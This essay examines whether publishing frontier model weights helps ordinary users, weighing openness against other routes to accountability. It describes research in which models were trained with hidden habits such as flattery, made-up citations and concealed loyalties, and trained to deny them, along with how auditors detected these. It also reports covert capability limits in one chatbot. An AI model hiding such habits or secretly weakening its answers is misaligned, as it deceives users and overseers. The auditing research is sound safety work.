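# Does open release of frontier AI models serve end users? Openness compared with other routes to accountability

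## What "open" means, who the end user is, and the argument in brief

Open release means publishing an AI model so that anyone can download and run it. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most companies at the frontier (the highest general capability available at the time) keep the finished model on their own machines and sell access to it. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish theirs, and OpenAI has published a few. Many people think publication protects the public, because a handful of firms can't control a technology that anyone can copy. Sceptics answer that chatbot users gain very little from this, because publishing a model obliges nobody to explain what the chatbot did, repair it or pay for the damage.

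The developer mainly publishes a file of weights. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. The weights and the architecture, which sets the order of the operations, are enough to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey of research on AI risk, calls a model "open-weight" when the public can download its weights. A model is closed when people can reach it only through an app or a programming interface.

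### How a question reaches a model

Take someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe to combine two medicines.

If the chatbot is closed, the question goes to machines that the developer controls. The developer's software usually puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the question, and may add web search results or facts about the user from earlier conversations. Filters may block or alter the answer before the user sees it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a product as a compound system and objects that nobody outside the company can tell whether a given behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it. The product also changes, sometimes without notice. The paper cites a test of whether models could identify prime numbers, in which the performance of GPT-3.5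 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A chatbot that gives a sound answer about medicines in spring may therefore not give one in summer. It is at least clear whose product this is, because one company trained the model, wrote the instructions and runs the service.

Now suppose the person uses an app that another company, such as a pharmacy chain, built on an open-weight model. The pharmacy chain is then the deployer. It may run the model itself or pay a host, a firm that runs published models on its own machines for a fee. It writes its own system prompt, chooses its own filters and perhaps fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. The weights are public, but the system prompt and filters can be as hidden as before. The user sees an ordinary chat window and may have no idea which model is answering.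 More companies may also be involved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as often the result of many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions.

This arrangement is probably common. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many different models, were open-weight. These figures don't show open-weight models' overall share of use, because they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. But they suggest that many people use open-weight models without having downloaded one.

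The person can also run the model at home. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov got Meta's LLaMA models to run on the kind of processors and memory that most computer owners already have. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studies the resulting program, llama.cpp, and the tools built on it, such as Ollama, which offers a catalogue of models to download, and LM Studio, which adds a desktop window. The question about medicines can then stay on the user's computer, and the model stays the same until the user replaces it. But the user is now both host and deployer, and has no service desk to turn to. Size also limits which models a user can run. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

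The end user is the person with the medicines, who in most cases has not trained, installed or configured anything. Debates about openness often shift from end users to a different group, "licensees". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguished the two when it listed the parties to its work on AI. In that list, end users consume a system's output, while licensees study, use, modify or share the system. Its examples of licensees are AI engineers and researchers in health and education. Most of the freedoms that openness confers go to licensees. The question here is whether those freedoms also help end users.

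### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". In the strict sense few of them are. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms real, the developer must release three things:

- the parameters, including the weights;
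- the complete code for training and running the system;
- "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition does not require the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says this is because the law often forbids sharing data, as with medical records, and because a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Some people object that anything less than full access to the data compromises transparency and reproducibility.

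Even the softer rule excludes nearly all well-known models. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them from research groups. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The situation is no better in 2026. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe the definition requires. So in practice, the debate about open release of frontier models is about open weights.

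The definition also sets no rules about safety or responsible conduct, which the Open Source Initiative regards as a separate topic. That is a reasonable choice for a licensing standard. But even this strictest form of openness is a set of permissions, so a developer whose model met the definition in full would still owe nothing under it to the person asking about medicines.

### Accountability and the four tests

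Supporters of open release often speak of accountability, a term that needs defining. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the government of the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens defined it narrowly. One party, the actor, must explain and defend what it did to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result.

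The forum must be a particular person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, so releasing information to the general public doesn't qualify. The actor must be obliged to come forward, whether by law or by informal pressure. Consequences must be possible, though they needn't always be imposed, and they can be fines, civil remedies or just a ruined reputation. For Bovens, this possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency alone is therefore not enough. It is a very important prerequisite because it can give a forum the information it needs, but it doesn't by itself bring anyone's conduct before a forum.

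Bovens had officials and public agencies in mind, but his definition also fits companies fairly well, since the actor may be any organisation and courts already judge companies. Under this definition, a developer that publishes its weights and then ignores all correspondence is not accountable. Outsiders may learn a good deal from the weights, but the developer has explained nothing to anyone and faces no consequences if the model turns out to have given dangerous advice.

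For an end user, the matter comes down to four tests, which apply equally to open release and to its rivals:

1. Can anyone find out how the product treats users?
2. Can the user change it or leave?
3. Must someone answer for harm?
4. Does this help people without technical skill?

The question of whether anyone can find out covers the information that Bovens treats as a prerequisite. The question of whether someone must answer covers the obligation, the judgement and the consequences. Bovens's definition doesn't include changing the product or leaving it. A customer who walks out of a bad restaurant, for example, hasn't held the cook to account. But being able to change or leave a product is a real power and much of what advocates of open weights promise, so omitting it would bias the comparison against them. The question about technical skill applies to all the others. The test is whether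 ordinary people benefit, even if they never inspect weights themselves. If a researcher finds a flaw and the deployer then fixes it, everyone who uses the app benefits.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, hardly anyone would want them, and the question of whether to release them would matter little. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Part of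 each lag is time since the open-weight model's release. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The true gap may be larger, because companies may reach a score privately well before they release a model.

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, gives the most detailed estimate for a single field. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on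 the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025.

Other estimates don't show the gap closing steadily. In October 2026, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, using Epoch AI's separate measure of cyber skill. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of around three months in October 2025, slightly less than the later figure of four months. The methods differ too much to infer a trend from these few points, and AISI warns against using cyber skills to infer other abilities.

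Open-weight models also lag further behind on some tasks than averages suggest. Mozilla found that closed models led most clearly in professional knowledge work and in handling very long texts. When models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. These gaps probably matter little for a question about two medicines. Someone content with the best chatbot of late summer could have had about the same performance from an open-weight model by early November. Lack of capability is therefore a poor reason to think that open release does nothing for users.

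Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and that fact set off the dispute that put the subject in the news.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was weighing measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). That day, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that the first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not the three leading developers of closed models. Of those three, OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic stayed out. By 3 August Microsoft counted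 more than 270 signatory organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, give customers more control and may improve safety, since many researchers can examine a published model and repair its weaknesses. They speak early on of "giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on", but the customers they go on to describe are organisations. These can keep hold of their own data, adapt models to their needs, avoid dependence on a single supplier and run models wherever "business requirements demand". Those benefits may be real and valuable, but they describe the position of the pharmacy chain, and the passage doesn't mention the person asking the chain's app about medicines. The omission is understandable, because the signatories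 were trying to head off restrictions rather than draft a consumer-protection law. Still, the letter barely discusses whether open weights empower users, so it offers little support for that claim.

The signatories also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepted that open weights expand access, give customers greater control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disagreed about safety, denying that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as the worrying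 case, because an attack might be quick and a defence could take years. He asked for tighter controls on chips and on large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei also made concessions, and his position is much closer to the letter's than the headlines suggested. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse and would shield American AI companies from competition. He also said that whether open models pose an extra risk should emerge from testing "rather than be decided in advance".

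Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and had released no open-weight ones, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, argued that Anthropic denies wanting to ban open-weight models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good. Many of the signatories sell the chips and hosting that these models need. From further left, Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, saw the industry's "open" and "safe" camps heading towards the same future. These motives don't settle who is right, but Scott's complaint points to a real gap. The letter's safety claims and Amodei's objections are mostly about attackers, defenders and states, and neither text proposes a way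 for users harmed by a chatbot to seek redress.

### The sceptical argument

Doubts about what openness can deliver are older than this quarrel. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, denied that open-weight models are a panacea for democratization, innovation and accountability. In a later article, *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), the same three legal scholars describe the question of openness as one of who controls AI, who benefits from it and who bears responsibility when it fails. Applied to the end user, the sceptical argument has five premises:

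1. **Weights reveal only part of what matters.** How a product treats someone also depends on the system prompt, the filters, the stored conversations and the company's own rules, and none of these come with the weights.
2. **Few users can run or change a frontier model.** Doing so takes equipment, time and skill that most people lack.
3. **The ability to switch is limited.** A rival model may exist while the user's history, habits and connected accounts stay with the old product.
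4. **Release ends the developer's control.** The developer can't recall, monitor or repair the copies that other people hold.
5. **No one need answer for harm.** Publication creates no duty towards an injured user, and each company involved can point to another.

Therefore, the sceptic concludes, open release by itself does little for the end user.

These premises are all plausible, but some are better supported than others. Both sides accept that release ends the developer's control, since the letter's signatories concede it. The effect on users is less clear, because a developer who can't repair a released model also can't impose an unwelcome "improvement" on it. AISI counts it among the benefits of open weights that providers can't change or withdraw a model somebody depends on. The premise about running models has less evidence behind it than one might expect. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026),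 a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves, found little earlier empirical research on what draws users to such models or puts them off.

The sceptic's boldest claim is that no one has to answer for harm done with open models. Bengio and colleagues say only that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Some lawyers, such as Atkinson (2025) in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, reject regulatory exemptions for open-source AI. If the makers of closed chatbots can also avoid answering for harm, the sceptic's claim is true of AI products in general and is not an argument against openness in particular.

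It also matters what the argument is supposed to prove, because three different conclusions tend to run together.

The mildest claim is that openness is insufficient, meaning that a user whose only protection is public weights lacks something important. This claim holds if publication leaves nobody obliged to answer for harm, even if all the other premises are false.

The premises would support the stronger conclusion that openness is useless to end users only if they held almost without exception and covered indirect benefits too. A single researcher whose findings lead to a safer app, or a cheap open-weight rival that forces a closed provider to lower its price, would count against that conclusion.

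The strongest claim is that openness is harmful, meaning that users end up worse off than if the same model had stayed closed. The five premises don't establish this, even if they are all true. Showing it would also require evidence that the loss of control harms users, and that this harm outweighs whatever they gain in privacy, price or choice.

Defenders of openness also blur these distinctions. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns that holding open models back will leave users and businesses reliant on a handful of firms for paywalled services. If he is right, openness has some use, but nobody would have to answer to the person who took the wrong medicines on a chatbot's advice.

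## What outsiders can learn from published weights

The sceptic's first premise is that weights reveal only part of what matters to a user. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access an outsider can have to a model. With black-box access, the outsider can only send questions and read the answers. With white-box access, the outsider has the full model and can examine its internal calculations and train it further. Grey-box access falls in between, as when a service also shows the probabilities of the possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data, code and documentation, how the company deploys it and the results of the company's own tests.

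Anyone with a chatbot account has black-box access. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access, but the outside-the-box information stays with the developer unless it publishes that too. White-box access clearly lets outsiders examine more of the model, but it is harder to say how much they can learn from it about the faults that affect users.

### Questions and answers only

Testers can learn quite a lot by questioning a model. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, one transcript proves that this can happen, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are good enough for existence proofs of this kind. But however many good answers they get, testers can't rule out a bad one, because there are far too many possible questions to try and they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can train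 the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

Fully closed products also hide the model's next-word probabilities, which most methods for estimating its confidence in a medical diagnosis rely on. A user can ask the chatbot how confident it is, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that a language model can't directly access its own output probabilities, so the figure it gives may not match them.

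Black-box testing does have an important advantage for end users, because it tests the product they actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The pharmacy chain's customer talks to a model that runs with the chain's own system prompt and filters. Someone who downloads the same weights and finds that they handle questions about medicines well would still have to test the app to learn whether it does too.

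### What the weights add

Published weights give outsiders a better way to search for failures. With them, a program can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and follow the changes that make a bad answer more likely. This is usually much more efficient than trying prompts blindly. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are both closed. So users of closed chatbots have probably benefited from other companies' open weights, at least where the chatbots' developers fixed the weaknesses.

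Outsiders with access to a model's weights can also find bias that ordinary questions miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) gave small open-weight models hypothetical decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses. The usual test for gender bias changes the applicant's gender in the text and checks whether the decision changes. Cyberey and colleagues instead left gender out of the text and altered the model's internal numbers. They used sentences full of gender stereotypes to find the direction in those numbers that separates masculine sentences from feminine ones. Then they gave the model a loan application with no gender stated, pushed its internal numbers along that direction and measured how much the decision changed.

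On the usual test, Meta's Llama 3.1 rated men and women within one percentage point of each other as credit risks. The internal test showed a 5% difference, to men's disadvantage. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, showed a racial gap in convictions of around 2.5% on the usual test and 20% on the internal one. Both tests found little bias in most models for admissions and medicine, which suggests that the internal test doesn't make every model look biased on every task.

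The 20% figure measures how strongly the model reacts to an artificial push, not how many more black defendants it would convict. When the researchers derived the direction from a different set of texts, the figure fell below 5%, but the effect still pointed the same way. In the usual test, which relies on prompts, the results changed direction with the wording. Saul-7B convicted black defendants slightly more often than white ones when the prompts signalled race through dialect, but much less often when they stated it outright. A tester who tried only the explicit wording would have concluded that the model favoured black defendants.

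Cyberey and colleagues knew which fault they were looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which the auditor doesn't know the fault in advance. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, another open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, making up citations or holding a secret political loyalty. They also trained each version not to admit to its habit. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version with various tools and submitted ten guesses about its habit.

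With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did not do much better. They helped somewhat on the easier versions and made almost no difference on others, and one of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The most successful tools prompted the model in unusual ways. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format and reached 58.0%. Others wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it, or had it write the user's next message. These methods beat chat only when a second AI model supplied large batches of varied prompts.

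This is a problem for Casper and colleagues, who hoped that looking inside a model could even show that a fault was absent. Their example was a chatbot pandering to its users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to their politics. That reasoning is sound, but the tools for applying it to an unknown fault aren't very good yet.

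Publishing weights is still useful, because an ordinary chat window doesn't allow the unusual kinds of questioning. A closed developer can choose whether to permit them, but anyone who has the weights can use them all without asking. On this evidence, much of what auditors gain from weights is the freedom to question the model without restrictions.

I would not lean on the exact percentages.

The agent ran on a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal tools. But even with the best tool, the agent missed the habit in about 40% of runs. The tool also lost most of its advantage on versions that had learned their habit from examples and had the most effective training against confessing. Users can take some comfort that flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment showed up reliably in ordinary chat.

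### Weights with data and code

Suppose a developer advertises its model's high score on a medical exam. Anyone with the weights can rerun the exam to check that the score wasn't made up. But if the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a rerun will produce the same inflated score. Checking for that properly requires the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen AI companies and found that twelve published results on what their models could do. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce those results, and none adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions.

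Some training data is also illegal to possess. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues cite his work and research by Abeba Birhane and colleagues as evidence of what outsiders can find when they have access to training data.

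Examining an image generator's weights would have been a very poor way to find those links, and outsiders can't search a dataset that a company keeps secret. So openness clearly helped, though slowly, since the list had been public since 2022. The remedy was also incomplete. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the list, took it offline, but models already trained on it stayed in circulation, including versions of Stable Diffusion whose weights people had downloaded to their own computers. A closed developer could have withdrawn its model everywhere at once, but outsiders might never have discovered the problem.

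Few developers publish a model's weights, data and training code together, as Mozilla says a Swiss public consortium did with a national model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies it assessed to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and to let external bodies such as auditors see that data.

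### Do open developers disclose more?

Publishing weights might still help users indirectly, if the companies that do it also tend to be frank about everything else. The Transparency Index is the best evidence on this. It gives each company a score out of 100, with one indicator per point, and awards the point if the company's disclosure is adequate. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Users have the most direct interest in the last group, which includes how long the company keeps their data, what the system prompt contains and whether the company reports incidents.

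The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the measurement changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. But some companies did disclose less than before. For example, OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies that the Index covered in both years.

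| Developer | Weights of flagship model | Main customers | Who drafted the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
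| DeepSeek | Open | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open | Both | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 |

The five open developers average 50 and the eight closed ones 35, and the open developers also lead in each of the three groups of indicators. Much of this lead is due to IBM, without which the open average is 39. The median is lower for the open developers, at 32, than for the closed ones, at 37. Wan and colleagues describe the open developers as split in two. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, average 30.

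The correlation also doesn't show that openness causes disclosure. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary consumers to ask how a model was made, and one of the three, Writer, keeps its weights closed. All three wrote their own reports, which let them reveal things that the Index team could not have found. The Index also awards a point for open weights, so the score partly measures openness itself.

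Publishing weights forces some disclosure, since it's hard to hide a model's size and architecture from people who have downloaded it. All five open developers scored at least 75% on basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed ones scored nothing. But this information is not much use to the person asking about medicines. DeepSeek scored nothing for disclosure about monitoring after release, or about protections in the products that other companies build on its model.

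Changes within a single company are more informative than comparisons between companies. Meta kept publishing weights, but its score still fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Mistral's flagship went from open to closed and its score fell from 55 to 18, which fits the idea that openness encourages disclosure. But a company might also close its weights and stop answering questions because it is becoming more secretive. Thirteen companies are too few to separate these explanations. Stanford HAI seems right to warn against assuming that open weights will bring wider transparency.

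### A limit that users couldn't see

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a serious problem without access to a model's weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some requests related to building cutting-edge AI (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The product visibly passed users to a less powerful model when a request touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology, but it gave no notice when it weakened its answers about frontier AI development.

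AI researchers and developers began objecting within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough, whereas an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would now fall back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

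Outsiders learned of these limits by reading a paragraph of plain English. It's hard to see how they would have found them by asking the model questions, since Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, and a deliberately weak answer looks much like an ordinary weak answer. If the limits worked through software around the model, published weights might not have revealed them either. People who ran the weights on their own machines would have avoided any such software, but that is a separate benefit from detecting the limits.

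This comes close to accountability by Bovens's definition. Journalists questioned Anthropic, which explained itself, took some damage to its reputation and changed the product. But the process began only because Anthropic had written the limits down. It also helped that the people affected were AI researchers, some of whom read system cards closely and have large audiences. If a chatbot quietly gave worse answers to people asking about medicines, they would be much less likely to notice, and even less likely to get an apology the next day.

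### Many eyes, and someone to act

The best case for publishing weights borrows an argument from open-source software. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", the programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s, meaning that if enough people can read a program, somebody will quickly spot and understand each fault. A version of this argument applies well to AI, because nobody needs the developer's permission to examine a published model, so the developer can't pick lenient examiners or suppress their results. Developers can give auditors similar access by agreement, without publishing anything, but then they usually choose the auditors. Cyberey and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Virginia, could test models from several companies by downloading them. Even Sheshadri and colleagues, nearly all of whom belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, built their test on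 open models from Meta and Alibaba.

Outside scrutiny is also getting easier, because AI agents can do some of the work. Wan and colleagues used one to search the public documents of the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For each company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, although people still had to remove its mistakes.

Still, published weights are harder to examine than published source code. A programmer can read code and see what each line is for, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so examiners rely on indirect methods that often fail. Publication also doesn't ensure that anyone will look closely. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Popular models get plenty of attention, but a version that a pharmacy chain has fine-tuned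 for its own app may get none. If the chain doesn't say which model it uses, its customers can't tell which published findings apply to them.

Somebody must also be able to act on what the examiners find. In a 2018 article about algorithms in general, *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that transparency can lose its purpose when nobody has the power to correct or punish the wrongdoing it exposes. They also objected that it leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, which hardly anyone with a question about two medicines can do.

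In the LAION-5B case, possessing the images was a crime, and police forces and child-protection organisations already existed to deal with them. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic faced angry customers whose opinion it cared about. No obvious person or group had a comparable role for the racial bias in Saul-7B. Three academics were able to find the bias because the weights were published, but publication didn't oblige anyone to reply, and a defendant whose case passed through such a model would probably never hear about the finding.

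## Whether ordinary users can run, change and keep an open model

The sceptic's second premise is that few users can run or change a frontier model. The licence is seldom the obstacle. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, lets anyone run, copy and modify the model free of charge, with extra conditions only for large businesses. But this doesn't help someone whose computer can't hold the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release, which makes a model available, from access, which is what people need to use it. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and skill) and utility (what the model can do for a particular person, such as answering in their language).

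### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a model at a reasonable speed only if the weights fit in its fast memory. A simple formula gives the amount:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Developers commonly use 16 or 32 bits for each one during training. People can then save memory by rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Google warns that models with fewer parameters or fewer bits are less capable, though they may be good enough for a given task.

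At 4 bits, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte (GB). The table applies the formula to five open-weight models. The sizes of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 come from their developers' model cards, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Gemma's size comes from LM Studio's catalogue. The other two sizes come from Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) and Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026).

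| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per word fragment | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 12.6 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1,370 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |

Actual requirements are somewhat higher. Kimi K3's published files total 1,560 GB, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). One reason is that its 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. The model also needs working memory for the conversation. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model, needed about 123 GB for this when handling the longest text it could accept.

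Four of the five models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, but a computer running them needs to hold them all. Nearly every layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 small networks, called experts. For each word fragment, a selector in each layer picks 16 of them, so the computer does calculations with less than 4% of the parameters. But the selectors pick again for every fragment, and nobody knows in advance which experts they will pick. A long answer may use most of them.

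The user could leave the experts on the computer's drive and fetch them when needed. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion parameters used for each word fragment take up 52 GB, which a drive that reads 7 GB a second would need about seven seconds to supply. The delay would be shorter because some experts would already be in memory, but an answer of a few hundred words could still take a large part of an hour. Using few parameters at a time makes a model faster, as LM Studio explains, but doesn't reduce its size.

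### What fits on a home computer

Manufacturers now sell computers designed to run AI models locally. Ackerman's *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (2026) lists desktops from Nvidia and AMD and a new family of laptops, and says the best versions have 128 GB of memory. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) puts the price of a MacBook that can run OpenAI's largest open model at $6,699.

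Even these machines are far too small for the leading open-weight models. GLM-5 would need the combined memory of three of them, and Kimi K3 at least eleven. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports running the model on sixteen data-centre processors. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of that processor at about $32,000 in early 2025, so sixteen would cost more than $500,000. Spheron quotes Moonshot as recommending 64 or more processors. Someone worried about losing access to Kimi K3 could keep a copy on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, but would have no way to run it.

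Models of about 30 billion parameters can run on some personal computers. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model that runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory. (Inkling 2 Small, despite its name, has 594 billion parameters and needs a data centre.) The 26-billion-parameter model would be hard to run on a laptop with 16 GB, because its weights would fill almost all the memory. That laptop could hold the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which Google says needs 6.7 GB. Google's smallest version for phones needs about 1 GB.

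Engineers keep finding ways to run larger models on the same hardware. Edge0 (2026), a company that makes models for personal devices, reports running a 145-billion-parameter model on a laptop with peak memory use of 29 GB. The formula gives 72.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so Edge0 must either compress the weights much further or keep some of them out of memory. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it's a reason not to treat today's limits as permanent.

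### How good the smaller models are

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The comparison ends in August 2025, so it doesn't show the current gap. Epoch AI's more recent average lag of four months covers open-weight models of any size, including those that need a data centre, so people who run models at home should expect a longer lag.

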